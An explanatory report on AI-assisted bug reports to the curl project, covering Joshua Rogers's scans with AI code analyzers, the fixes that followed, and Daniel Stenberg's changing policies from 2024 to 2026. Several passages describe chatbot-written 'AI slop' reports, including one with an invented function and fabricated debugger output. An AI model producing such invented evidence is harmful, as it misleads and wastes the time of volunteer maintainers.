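# Joshua Rogers's AI-assisted bug reports to curl and Daniel Stenberg's response

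## Curl and its AI-written security reports before September 2025

Curl is a free, open-source program that fetches and sends data over networks. In September and October 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent its maintainers several hundred possible defects that he had found with AI tools. Dozens of them led to fixes. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, publicly praised the findings, which surprised people who knew his views. He had complained since January 2024 about false security reports written with AI, and in May 2025 he said he had yet to see a valid AI-written report.

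Stenberg wrote in *A new breed of analyzers*, a blog post of 10 October 2025, that curl has almost 180,000 lines of C code, excluding blank lines. That is about 637,000 words, somewhat more than *War and Peace*. The code handles 28 URL schemes (the part of an address before the colon, such as "https" or "ftp") and has run on over 100 operating systems. It dates back to late 1996, and more than 1,400 people have contributed to it. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles run software that includes curl. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), a report on one of Stenberg's talks, gives Stenberg's estimate of up to 30 billion installations.

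Curl's staff is small by comparison. The slides for that talk, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (Stenberg, 2026), list one full-time employee, Stenberg himself. His speaker biography for the German open-source conference FrOSCon, *Daniel Stenberg*, describes him as a Swedish expert on internet protocols who works for wolfSSL.

### How curl looked for bugs

A bug is any defect in a program, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. When curl's maintainers confirm a vulnerability, they rate it LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL and publish it with a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of confirmed vulnerabilities.

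Before that, the curl team has to triage reports, deciding which are real, how serious they are and what to do about them. This can take days, as in a case Stenberg (2025) described in *Daniel's week, August 8, 2025*. A reporter had found a failure that appeared reliably only with several hundred transfers running at once. Stenberg spent several hours tracing it to a mistake in the structure that sorts transfers by their time limits. He then had to work out whether an attacker could trigger it, and with what consequences. After a few more days of discussion, the team concluded that it was not a vulnerability, though the report had led to two bug fixes.

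Much of the search for bugs is automatic. Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of malformed inputs to make it fail. Static analysis, called SAST in the security industry, searches source code for defects without running the program. Because it is based on what the code might do, it also reports false positives, which someone has to identify and discard.

Curl already used many automated tools to check its code. In the October post Stenberg listed compilers set to their strictest warnings, the analyzers scan-build, clang-tidy, CodeSonar, Coverity and CodeQL, and OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service that Google runs for open-source projects. The maintainers fix everything these tools report. The programmer Simon Willison noted that curl also bans several error-prone C functions, and that an automatic check rejects changes that use them.

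Stenberg (2024), in *curl HTTP/3 security audit*, reported that professionals had also spent several weeks inspecting curl's code for HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol, and found no serious flaw. The audit did reveal that the project had accidentally reduced the amount of code its fuzzing covered, and that nobody had noticed. Restoring the coverage did not lead to a rush of new bugs.

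The older analyzers could not check all of curl's code, because they need a working build and people can build curl with countless combinations of optional libraries and operating systems. Still, the maintainers had already dealt with every warning, so they had little reason to expect hundreds of new findings from another scanner.

### The bounty and the first AI slop

Outsiders sent suspected vulnerabilities to curl through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for many software makers. From 2019 until January 2026, the project also ran a bug bounty there, which paid for valid reports. According to Brockmeier, it offered $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg thought the top figure explained why so many reporters called their findings critical.

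Stenberg published his first blog post on AI, *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, in January 2024. He wrote that the bounty had always drawn people who ran a simple scanner and sent in whatever it printed, but that those reports were easy to spot and reject. Bad reports written with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, took longer to reject because they came in good English, with plausible detail and sometimes a proposed fix.

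The post gives two examples. In the first, a user claimed that the details of a serious vulnerability had leaked the day before curl was due to publish them. The user said they had asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which had combined facts about older vulnerabilities. The team closed the report quickly. In the second, from 28 December 2023, a user claimed that curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections, could write past the end of a block of memory. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the problem, then asked the user where it was. The user's account kept changing, and he closed the report that afternoon. He saw several signs that an LLM had written the replies but could not be sure.

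Stenberg was convinced that someone would build AI tools that found security problems at least part of the time. He also suspected that even a tiny amount of intelligent human checking would make their results much better, and that this would stay true for a long time. He objected to people passing on a chatbot's answer without checking it. In the RedMonk interview *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, he said people usually produce what he calls AI slop by asking ChatGPT for the security problem in curl and telling it to make the problem sound horrible and fill at least 400 lines.

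### A bogus report and the rules of May 2025

On 4 May 2025 the HackerOne user evilginx (2025) claimed in *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory by making two streams of data depend on each other, and might then be able to run code on the victim's machine. The report contained what a maintainer would hope to find in a real one: changes that turn an ordinary server program into a hostile one, scripts to launch the attack, and output from GDB, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. The output showed curl crashing inside a named function.

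According to Stenberg's slides, the function did not exist, the GDB session and the memory values it displayed were made up, and the crash does not happen.

None of that is visible on a first reading. Anyone checking the report has to look for the function, and searching curl's own files may not be enough because curl leaves part of its HTTP/3 work to outside libraries. The checker must then build the altered server and run the attack. A crash would prove the bug, but if nothing crashes, the report may be false or the checker's setup may differ from the reporter's. Asking the reporter seldom helps because, as Stenberg told his audience, the maintainer ends up talking to a chatbot through a human. He admitted that he "wasted far too much time" on this report.

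Two days later Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which Stenberg set out new rules. Stenberg had posted it on LinkedIn, according to heise online's *cURL maintainer*. Everyone reporting a security problem through HackerOne now had to say whether they had used AI to find it or write the report, and those who said yes could expect questions testing whether they understood it. The project would instantly ban anyone whose report it judged to be AI slop. Stenberg compared the flood of these reports to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by swamping it with traffic. He added that curl had still not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help."

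That sentence could cover only the AI use that maintainers knew about or could recognize. If a competent researcher had found a real flaw with a chatbot, checked it and written it up in plain words, the report would have shown no sign of AI use, and before May reporters did not have to disclose it. The statement is therefore good evidence about the reports that looked like AI work, and weaker evidence about what AI had contributed overall. It also contained no prediction about future reports, and the new rules did not forbid AI. Open Source Security's *Curl vs AI* (2025), a podcast episode from the same month, discusses the guidelines for acceptable AI use that curl set alongside the bans.

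The rules did little to reduce the number of AI-written reports. Brockmeier reports that three or four people answered the question honestly, and then reporters stopped admitting to AI use. Banned users could open new accounts.

### The count in summer 2025

Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, published on 14 July, estimated that AI slop made up about 20% of the year's submissions and real vulnerabilities about 5%. On 1 August Stenberg (2025) gave exact figures in a weekly email. They can stand beside the totals he had published in January 2024:

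| Outcome of report | 2019 to January 2024 | January to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 64 (15%) | 5 (7%) |
| Ordinary bug or similar | 77 (19%) | 18 (26%) |
| Neither | 274 (66%) | 46 (67%) |
| *of which labeled AI slop* | *no count* | *15 (22%)* |
| All reports | 415 | 69 |

About two-thirds of reports were worthless in 2025, the same share as in the bounty's first years, when few people had a chatbot to ask. The share of real vulnerabilities had halved, though that figure rests on only five vulnerabilities. Reports also came faster, at a yearly rate of nearly 120, up from roughly 85. Stenberg complained most about the change in how long each bad report took to handle, which these figures do not measure.

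In July, Stenberg gave some idea of how much time the reports took. Curl's security team had seven members, and three or four of them would each spend between half an hour and three hours on a report, so a single false one took between one and a half and twelve hours of work. Eight had arrived in the week before he wrote. Some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl, and one bad report could use up all of it. He wrote that "human slop", equally poor reports with no obvious sign of AI, had the same effect.

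Stenberg considered charging a fee to submit a report, with a refund for good ones, but found the idea hostile for a project that wanted to stay open to everyone. Dropping the rewards would discourage some skilled researchers as well as people who only wanted the money. It also might not stop the flood of bad reports, because many reporters seemed to believe they were helping. He decided to spend the rest of 2025 thinking it over.

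On 16 August Stenberg gave a keynote at FrOSCon in Bonn called *AI slop attacks on the curl project*. The abstract describes users who ask a chatbot for security problems, get an answer that sounds right and submit it, which leaves everyone worse off. It does not cover systems built specifically to find bugs. In a blog post with the same title, Stenberg (2025) recalled that the audience filled a few hundred seats and spilled onto the stairs.

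### Google's Big Sleep report

Five days before he spoke, curl had received a different kind of report. It came from Big Sleep, which Google's *A summer of security* describes as an AI agent that searches for unknown vulnerabilities in software. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, built it with Project Zero, a team of Google security researchers. The previous autumn, Google Project Zero (2024) had announced the agent's first real-world find, a memory error in the database engine SQLite.

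The curl flaw, CVE-2025-9086, concerned cookies, the small pieces of data that websites store with a visitor, often to keep the visitor logged in. A site with an encrypted connection can mark a cookie as secure, and the unencrypted version of the same site must then not overwrite it. The project's advisory, curl's *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025), sets out how this protection could fail:

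1. Curl receives a secure cookie from the encrypted site.
2. Something, such as a redirect, sends curl to the unencrypted site of the same name.
3. That site sets a cookie with the same name and "/" as its path. Curl ought to ignore it.
4. While comparing the paths, curl reads past the end of a one-byte block of memory. Depending on what lies beyond, it may crash, or it may let the unencrypted site replace the secure cookie.

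The maintainers rated the flaw's severity LOW. An attacker would have to control the unencrypted site or intercept the connection, and could not choose what lay in the neighboring memory. Stenberg wrote the fix, which shipped on 10 September in version 8.16.0, and the report earned a $505 bounty, according to OSV's *CURL-CVE-2025-9086*, an entry in a public vulnerability database.

The advisory at first traced the bug to version 7.31.0, from 2013, which would have meant that every analyzer, fuzzer and auditor had missed it for twelve years. A later version of the record, curl's *CVE-2025-9086*, lists only versions 8.13.0 to 8.15.0, all from 2025. That makes the find less dramatic, but the bug was in both of curl's most recent releases as of 1 August, when Stenberg wrote that nobody knew of a vulnerability in either.

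The day after the keynote, Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Daniel's week, August 17, 2025* that curl had received a report of a genuine vulnerability after more than thirty false alarms in a row. He thought, but was not sure, that AI had been involved. If it had, this was the first real issue anyone had found in curl with AI. By October he was slightly more confident, calling it the first report he had received that seemed to have used AI to identify a security problem accurately. He still did not know how much of the research and the report was human work, and said the whole exchange had "felt very human."

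One possible explanation is that Google handled the curl flaw like other Big Sleep finds, and Stenberg was corresponding with a person about a bug that a machine had found on its own. Slashdot quotes a Google spokesperson, Kimberly Samra, on a batch of those finds that included flaws in the video library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. Samra said the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without human intervention, and a human expert had then checked the findings before Google reported them.

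## How Rogers found the bugs and what curl fixed, September and October 2025

Joshua Rogers is an Australian who had worked in computer security for 15 years, part of that time in Poland at the browser maker Opera Software, according to *AI slop?*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen. In 2025 he was working for a cryptocurrency company that wanted help with its code reviews. He told Bressers, host of the Open Source Security podcast, that he signed up for free trials of several AI code scanners, which are static analysis tools that use an LLM to read and judge code. He ran them on open-source programs he used. He later called the choice of curl calculated, because the project was famous for denouncing AI slop.

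### The trial of five scanners

Searching Google for such products mostly brought up blog posts, academic papers and older tools with "AI" added to the name. Rogers found his candidates on Reddit, and a friend found others in a database of startups. He tested five of them on sample code containing 14 known kinds of weakness, then on large open-source programs. Rogers, in *Hacking with AI SASTs*, gave these results:

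| Scanner | Share of sample vulnerabilities found | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath | Practically 100% | Hundreds of real bugs in open-source programs, many duplicates |
| Almanax | 85% | Weak on flaws that span several files |
| Corgea | 80% | Major flaws in large programs, about 50% false positives |
| Gecko | Almost none | Almost nothing in open-source programs |
| Amplify | Almost none | Nearly all findings were false positives |

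Corgea scored 80% and Almanax 85%, but Rogers ranked Corgea higher because it did better on large programs. He did not say how many samples he used, so the difference in scores may mean little.

Rogers wrote that nobody had paid him for the review or given him any incentive, and that the companies had not known he would publish one. He added that he would gladly take money or shares from any of them to find bugs in open-source software and advertise the product that found the bugs.

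### How a scan works

Rogers warned that he did not truly know how any of the products worked inside. He drew on what they displayed during scans and on ZeroPath's description of its own method, and assumed that the others were similar. His account has roughly five steps:

1. **Indexing.** The user uploads the source code or links to it, and the tool prepares it for searching. Rogers guessed that this means turning passages into lists of numbers, so that the tool can retrieve related ones, and mapping the code's grammatical structure. Some tools also try to establish what the program is for. A proxy server, for example, is supposed to connect to whatever address a user gives it, while in another program that could be a vulnerability.
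2. **Choosing code to examine.** A program of curl's size is too big for someone to hand to a model with a request to find the vulnerabilities. Some products therefore run older analyzers with very loose rules, which flag many harmless places along with the bad ones, and have the model investigate each.
3. **Questioning the model.** ZeroPath's detailed output indicated that it also goes through the code function by function, asking the model whether each one might contain a vulnerability. Rogers could not tell whether its competitors do this.
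4. **Tracing data.** For each suspicious place, the tool looks up the other functions involved and follows values through them, to see whether an attacker's input could get there.
5. **Filtering.** The tool tries to discard false positives, such as problems that a check elsewhere already prevents. It also merges duplicates and rates how serious each finding is.

The output is a list of candidate issues, which are possible defects that no maintainer has judged yet. Rogers found the filtering inconsistent. ZeroPath misread C macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler expands before translating a program, and so reported problems that did not exist. It also listed some problems twice. Rogers ignored the severity ratings because he had seen critical flaws rated as minor and trivial ones rated as critical.

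### Rogers's procedure

Scanning the same code twice with one of these tools gives different results, which Rogers treated as an advantage. He would run a full scan, run it again, add his own rule in plain English, and scan a third time.

The rule covered ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities, provided they could cause crashes or serious malfunctions. Under it, the model also had to work out what the programmer had intended and report a bug wherever "the intent disagrees with the actual code written." ZeroPath marks findings that come from a user's rule, and Rogers wrote that this rule had produced many of his critical findings across all the software he scanned.

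He then checked the results. When he could not follow a description, he gave it to ChatGPT with the relevant files and asked whether the bug was real. If ChatGPT needed more context, he had it write search commands for him to run on the rest of the code. He also had it write small programs to trigger some of the bugs. A program that triggers a bug is much better evidence than ChatGPT's answer, which may repeat the scanner's mistake. Most of the scanners could also propose fixes, which Rogers used mainly to understand the problems. He told Bressers he did not think he had forwarded any unchanged.

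Rogers's rules did not always work. He had once found, by hand, a flaw in image-size, a JavaScript package with 14.5 million weekly downloads that reads the dimensions of images. Some image formats store their data in "boxes," each of which begins with its own size. The package adds that size to its current position to reach the next box, so if the size is zero, it reads the same box forever. None of the scanners found this flaw, even after Rogers wrote a rule that described infinite loops and gave examples. He had few other ways to test what the tools missed in real software, because a scanner may recognize an old bug from its CVE entry.

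### The Kerberos report and the unreviewed list

Rogers hesitated to write to curl. He told Elektroniktidningen that he could see the bugs in the code but feared there was a 0.001% chance he was wrong and would end up in Stenberg's public collection of slop reports.

Rogers's report of 16 September 2025 concerned krb5-ftp, the code that let curl log in to file servers with Kerberos, an authentication system common in large organizations. Stenberg (2025) explained in *Bye bye Kerberos FTP* that the flaw might have let a malicious server write past the end of a block of memory. But the change that introduced the flaw, which Stenberg made in May 2024, also contained a mistake that stopped the feature from working. Nobody could reach the vulnerability, so it received no CVE. In over a year of releases, no users had complained about the broken feature, and the maintainers deleted it.

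Accounts differ on who noticed that the feature was broken. Stenberg wrote that the report had identified both mistakes, while Rogers recalled on the podcast that the problem became clear as he and the curl team worked through the report.

Rogers sent more reports, covering largely unrelated parts of curl that Stenberg had not touched for years. After about 15 reports, Stenberg emailed to ask where they came from. Rogers explained, and Stenberg asked for the whole unreviewed list so that he could triage it himself. The list contained more than 200 candidate issues, which Stenberg and Stefan Eissing, another curl developer, worked through in a couple of days.

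For most of the bugs, Rogers chose the scanner, wrote the rule and ran the scans, but the maintainers decided which findings were real. As a rough guide to the proportions, Rogers submitted 20 fixes and the maintainers made about 130 more from the raw output, according to the vendor's own account (ZeroPath, 2025). Stenberg could work through the output quickly because he knew the code. Rogers admitted that in unfamiliar programs he sometimes could not understand a finding even though he understood every word of it.

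### Three of the bugs

**A login method that would not go away.** SASL is a framework that lets a program and a server agree on how to log in. Curl stores the available methods as a row of bits, with 1 for each method it may still try. A comment in the code said "Remove the offending mechanism from the supported list," and the line below it was:

`sasl->authmechs ^= sasl->authused;`

The symbol `^` stands for XOR, which flips a bit in the first value wherever the second value has a 1. The usual way to remove an item is AND NOT, which sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before. Suppose there are three methods and curl wants to remove the one on the right:

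| Methods available | Method to remove | Result with XOR | Result with AND NOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 001 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 001 | **101** | 100 |

XOR removes the method if it is on the list and adds it if it is not. ZeroPath says the line does the opposite of removing the method, which is true only when the method is already off the list. As a result, according to Rogers in *Retrospective*, curl could fail to disable a method that the server offered but curl did not support.

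One bug was a memory leak in curl's code for Kerberos logins, which uses a programming interface called GSSAPI. A function allocates memory to decode a security message from the server, then checks that the result is exactly four bytes long. If it isn't, the function returns an error before reaching the instruction that frees the memory. A hostile server could repeatedly send messages of the wrong length until a long-running program ran out of memory. Stenberg thought the bug looked easy to spot in hindsight, but it had been in the code for over a decade.

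**Mail sent without encryption.** When curl connects to a mail server to send a message, the server lists the features it supports. The keyword STARTTLS means the connection can switch to encryption. The standard for SMTP, the protocol for sending mail, requires programs to recognize such keywords in capital or small letters, but curl's comparison was case-sensitive. If a server announced "starttls," curl would miss the keyword and could send the mail unencrypted. The code for IMAP, a protocol for reading mail, had the same fault.

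### Why curl's other tools missed them

Older analyzers routinely look for leaks like the one in the GSSAPI code, but they work from a build, and only builds with a Kerberos library contain that code. ZeroPath reads all the source files without building anything. Stenberg thought this was one of the main reasons it found so much, because it checked code that hardly any other analyzer had examined.

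A lack of builds is a weaker explanation for the other two bugs. Both lines are valid C and run as written. The SASL line is wrong only because it conflicts with the comment above it, and the SMTP comparison only because it conflicts with a published standard. Rogers compared older analyzers to spell-checkers, which work from a fixed list of errors, and the AI scanners to grammar checkers, which use context.

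The same ability led to several other findings. In TFTP, a simple file transfer protocol, a client should accept data only from the port the server first replied from. Curl accepted it from anywhere, so someone on the same network could have inserted their own data. In another case, a comment described an argument as optional, but omitting it would crash the program. The code was right, and the maintainers corrected the comment. Stenberg noted that relying on comments can also cause false positives when they are out of date.

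It is less clear where the scanner's information about the standards came from. ZeroPath's post suggests that its system looks up every relevant standard. But Rogers saw no sign that any of the products had access to the internet or online documentation, so the information probably came from the underlying models' training data.

ZeroPath also makes the overly broad claim that no traditional scanner would ever have detected the findings in its post, because they are logic flaws. The post includes dozens of memory leaks, and Stenberg described most of the findings as typical of what code analyzers report: mixed-up variables, misread return codes and small leaks in unusual situations.

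### How many bugs there were

Published totals for the fixes run from 22 to 170, because people counted at different times and did not all count the same thing. Willison, in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, searched curl's public record for closed pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that mentioned Rogers's data. The other figures come from the people involved:

| Date in 2025 | Fixes | Counted by | What the figure covers |
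|---|---|---|---|
| September | 22 | Stenberg | Rogers's first list, partly reviewed |
| 2 October | 49 | Willison | Closed pull requests |
| 10 October | About 50 | Stenberg | Rogers's first list, fully reviewed |
| 10 October | About 100 | Stenberg | Running total from AI tools |
| 17 October | About 120 | Stenberg | ZeroPath and Aisle |
| October, after the 10th | About 150 | Rogers | ZeroPath |
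| 21 October | Nearly 170 | ZeroPath | ZeroPath |

The figure of 120 is calculated from *Daniel's week, October 17, 2025*, in which Stenberg (2025) reported that the team had gone through all 809 candidate issues from ZeroPath and Aisle and had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them. Stanislav Fort, a researcher at the company Aisle, had been scanning curl at the same time with his own tools.

The totals for ZeroPath alone are higher than Stenberg's total for both, though they should be lower. Some of the gap may be because work continued in the days between the counts and one problem can take more than one patch. ZeroPath's figures are also inconsistent, since the vendor gives a total of 170 fixes, but 20 from Rogers and about 130 from the maintainers make about 150. Rogers's post doesn't settle the matter, because it shares long passages with ZeroPath's almost word for word. It is safe to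 say there were well over 100 fixes.

By 10 October, Rogers had sent curl a list of more than 200 candidate issues and then lists of 47 and 158, for a total of over 400. Fort had sent about 20. A week later the combined total had reached 809. By then curl had its own access to ZeroPath and had run more scans, but Stenberg did not say how many candidates came from each source or whether he had removed duplicates. He recalled in a later post, *AIxCC curl details*, that ZeroPath had produced over 600. If those were all among the 809, up to 200 came from Aisle.

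Rogers estimated that ZeroPath had found 98% of the bugs reported and fixed. He seems to have meant the bugs from his own scans, so the figure compares ZeroPath with the other products he tried and is little use for judging Aisle.

### How many were false, and how serious the rest were

The maintainers fixed about a quarter of the first list. Of the roughly 600 candidates that came later, they fixed about 70, or one in eight. The lower rate fits Stenberg's remark on 17 October that the easy fixes were mostly done and the returns were diminishing.

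Rogers reported that Stenberg had put ZeroPath's false positives at around 20%. On a list of 200, that would be about 40. With 50 fixes, about 110 candidates would be neither fixed nor false positives. Stenberg described these as minor issues that the team did not think worth changing or did not quite agree with.

In *Daniel's week, October 31, 2025*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that the maintainers were struggling somewhat with the large number of ZeroPath findings and had given several of the descriptions to another AI system, Artiphishell, which triggered two of the reported problems. The maintainers dismissed one after finding that curl was working as intended, and they were still investigating the other.

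Most of the real bugs were small. In an email quoted in Slashdot's *AI Slop?* (2025), Stenberg called them "tiny mistakes and nits" that curl was still better off fixing, though he thought several were quite impressive. None of the first 50 was critical. Rogers told Bressers that most were in old code. He also said that his scans of other programs, including a logging component of the administrator tool sudo, had found critical flaws.

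The number was also less unusual for curl than it looked from outside. Stenberg wrote that fixing several hundred bugs per release was normal. Version 8.17.0, which included these fixes, came out on 5 November 2025. Its last release candidate already had more than 400 bug fixes, a record for the project, and well over half of them were unrelated to Rogers's lists.

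## What Stenberg and other maintainers concluded, October 2025 to December 2026

Stenberg first praised Rogers's list in September 2025, while he was still working through it, writing on the social network Mastodon, "Actually truly awesome findings." Willison reproduced the post in *7 posts tagged “daniel-stenberg”*. The post spread a few weeks later, when readers of the programmers' forum Hacker News found it and the technology news site The Register wrote about it. Stenberg reportedly told The Register that the episode had not changed his views on AI much.

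Stenberg had been less opposed to AI tools than his reputation suggested. In his January 2024 post, he had already predicted that useful AI tools would come, especially with some human checking, which is roughly how Rogers worked. Willison similarly thought the episode showed how much more interesting the tools become when experienced professionals use them.

Rogers's lists were good evidence that AI code scanners work, but much weaker evidence on whether maintainers should read AI-written reports from strangers or whether AI is good for open-source software in general. Stenberg's answers to these questions changed at different times.

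### The verdict of autumn 2025

In his October post, Stenberg treated AI scanners as the latest in a series of improvements. Compilers began to warn about more mistakes in the early 2000s, code analyzers then found others, and fuzzing found still more in the mid-2010s. Under the heading "More evolution than revolution," he called the new tools an excellent assistant that did not drastically change how the team worked. He added that he might be speaking too early.

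Stenberg also wondered on 3 October how hard it would be to silence false positives from AI scanners, because they give different results on each run. Curl had dropped some older analyzers because the maintainers could not stop them from repeating warnings the team had already examined and rejected.

Stenberg also had ethical doubts, separate from the question of accuracy. "The AI engines burn the forests," he wrote, and their makers build them from other people's code and work. Using them to search for bugs at least did not put copies of someone else's code into curl, but he left open whether that was enough to justify using them.

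Meanwhile, bad reports kept coming. In *Daniel's week, December 13, 2025*, Stenberg (2025) counted six reports through HackerOne that week. Two were clearly AI slop, and one was a real vulnerability. Two other vulnerabilities were already waiting for the next release. AI tools had helped find all three, so a maintainer who ignored everything found with AI would have missed them.

### The end of the bounty

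Curl ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026 because of the junk reports. At the same time, it moved security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, where the project keeps its code. In *Daniel's week, February 12, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that fewer reports were arriving, but it was too early to tell whether this would last. Some AI slop had already arrived through GitHub.

Stenberg (2026) explained in *curl security moves again* that the move to GitHub had been a mistake. The curl team publishes all reports once it has dealt with them, including the wrong ones, and labels the slop to keep count, but GitHub's system allowed neither. It also sent the full text of confidential reports by email, and the team could not turn this off. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

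Stenberg wondered whether this would bring the slop back. Reports returned in larger numbers than before, but very few were slop. He thought this was mainly because the tools had improved, according to *New problem*, a spring 2026 article in Elektroniktidningen.

The end of the bounty may have helped by driving away people who only wanted money. But it is a poor explanation for the increase in good reports, because skilled researchers also lost their reward.

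### More reports, and better ones

In *High-Quality Chaos*, a blog post of 22 April, Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. The team was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than in 2024 and about twice that of early 2025. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI use, such as their phrasing and the very detailed duplicates that different people sent in.

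A larger share of reports also identified ordinary bugs. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) put the average at about 43% for 2026 up to November, compared with 26% in the first seven months of 2025. Together, the two figures for 2026 suggest that nearly 60% of reports identified a real problem, up from a third.

The other 40% still took up time. If curl received one report a day, that share would come to about 150 a year, nearly twice the rate of worthless reports in early 2025, although some were probably duplicates of real bugs. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop*, on 22 October, that slop had been practically gone since spring, but he meant reports of invented problems. Many reports were still wrong about whether a bug mattered for security.

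The number of confirmed vulnerabilities grew faster than Stenberg expected:

| Date in 2026 | CVEs published so far that year | Confirmed and awaiting release | Forecast for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April | *not given* | At least 6 | Close to 50 |
| 26 May | About 18 | 12 | At least 60 |
| 18 September | 45 | At least 20 | Perhaps more than 80 |
| 16 October | 69 | 5 | *none* |
| 5 December | 69 | 19 | *none* |

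The figure of 69 combines the 45 CVEs in *Daniel's week, September 18, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) with the 24 that curl published with its October release, as reported in *Daniel's week, October 16, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). If curl publishes all 19 CVEs listed in *Daniel's week, December 5, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) with the release planned for 9 December, the year's total will be 88, more than the bounty produced from 2019 to January 2024.

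Stenberg (2026) gave a slightly lower figure on 17 November in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, counting 81 vulnerabilities that the team had confirmed since the start of the year. The figures differ partly because the January release included some vulnerabilities that the team had confirmed in 2025.

Nearly all of these flaws were minor. In May, Stenberg noted that curl had not published a vulnerability rated HIGH since October 2023. The AI company Anthropic reported one in September 2026.

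### The strain on the team

Good reports take longer to handle than bad ones. In *The pressure*, a post of 26 May, Stenberg listed the work that a real vulnerability required beyond triage: writing a fix, finding when the flaw entered the code, writing a public advisory, and discussing all this with the reporter and the security team. Curl was receiving more than one report per day, four to five times the 2024 rate. His wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time, and he thought he might soon have to reduce them.

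AI made reports much easier to write, but it did less to help maintainers judge them. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for a talk on 6 October, Stenberg (2026) estimated that each report took maintainers hours or days. He considered AI great at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether they mattered for security. Reports now usually included a working demonstration of the problem, once one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job, but they ran to hundreds of lines and were often repetitive.

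Stenberg wanted companies that use curl to pay for more developers, though he did not expect them to. Many projects have even fewer people than curl. The Linux news site LWN quoted him as saying that the median number of maintainers is one.

The curl team decided to take a break, and Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that it would accept no vulnerability reports, through HackerOne or by email, from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. Paying customers kept their support. Curl assigns its own CVE numbers, and the rules for organizations that do so require a response to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg said another body could handle any emergency, and none arose.

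In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and returned to features they had neglected. No companies bought a support contract to get cover for July, so he concluded that commercial users were not worried, though they may not have known about the pause. He could not yet say whether attackers had benefited from it, but he thought it unlikely.

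The backlog Stenberg had feared did not appear. Curl received seven reports in the first week of August, one of which was a real LOW-severity vulnerability, according to *Daniel's week, August 8, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). Other projects whose security teams he belonged to had stayed open, and the flow of reports to them had hardly slowed.

### Minor vulnerabilities in public

The relief ended in mid-October, when about ten reports a day arrived for several days. curl then changed its rules again, as Stenberg (2026) described in *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*. From 26 October, reporters had to file LOW and MEDIUM severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, while HIGH and CRITICAL reports would stay private.

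Software projects normally keep a vulnerability secret until they release a fix, so that attackers cannot use it first. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepted that handling flaws publicly would give attackers slightly more time, so he limited the new rule to minor ones. In return, outsiders could help judge reports and check fixes. Researchers were already running AI tools on each set of announced fixes to look for similar mistakes, and he wanted them to do this before the release.

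The maintainers began to raise the standard for LOW. Many of the new reports described strange combinations of options that no real program was likely to use, and Stenberg saw no benefit to users in publishing CVEs for them. The team had considered dismissing all LOW reports, but if curl refuses to issue a CVE for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another organization will then issue it.

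This makes the later confirmation rates harder to compare with earlier ones. For example, *Daniel's week, November 21, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) records eight reports that week and no confirmed vulnerabilities. That may be because the reports were weaker or because the maintainers were stricter. Stenberg did find it easier to downgrade a report to an ordinary bug once it was on GitHub.

### How curl came to use AI itself

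In October 2025 curl's automatic checks on code changes did not include an AI analyzer, though Stenberg hoped to add one or more. He had tried using Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, to review proposed changes and found it mostly underwhelming. He did not use AI in his own programming apart from occasional small experiments.

The following month he switched on a review bot from Augment Code for contributors who wanted it. He wrote in *Daniel's week, November 28, 2025* that he was not convinced it would help (Stenberg, 2025). In December he began using two AI reviewers to check his own changes.

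By May 2026 the project was using Copilot and Augment to review changes, and Stenberg thought the code would be worse without them. The team had also scanned curl with ZeroPath, Aisle's tools and OpenAI's Codex Security. He wrote that AI analyzers were significantly better at finding flaws than any traditional analyzer, and that projects that didn't use them gave attackers time to find the flaws first. This endorsement was stronger than his October one, but he had still not seen AI find a new kind of vulnerability.

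In *A human in control*, Stenberg (2026) placed himself between programmers who let AI agents change code that nobody has read and people who reject anything connected with AI. He did not let AI tools make decisions, and people still approved every change that went into curl. Human reviewers were better at keeping a change consistent with the rest of curl, but on complicated changes the AI tools often found another problem or two after the human reviewers had finished.

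AI also brought curl more contributors, with mixed results. In October 2026 Stenberg complained that some people were submitting AI-written changes with long AI-written explanations, and he suspected they understood neither the changes nor the explanations. The project limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time, whether or not they used AI.

A month later Stenberg reported that curl had merged code from over 200 people in 2026, more than in any previous year. Five newcomers had each made at least ten changes. Many of the new contributors had help from AI, and he welcomed them, though he was spending more time on reviews.

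### Whether other maintainers changed their minds

In April 2026 Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other open-source projects were also receiving more and better reports. He listed 28 that were, including curl, the Linux kernel, Python, Firefox, Git, Django and Ruby.

Stenberg called the poll unscientific. The respondents were his friends and followers, and he did not say how many people, if any, disagreed. One of the 28 projects was wolfSSL, which his employer develops. He published no figures from the other projects, but noted that their volumes varied. The poll shows that many well-known projects had noticed the same trend, but not how common it was among the much larger number of small projects.

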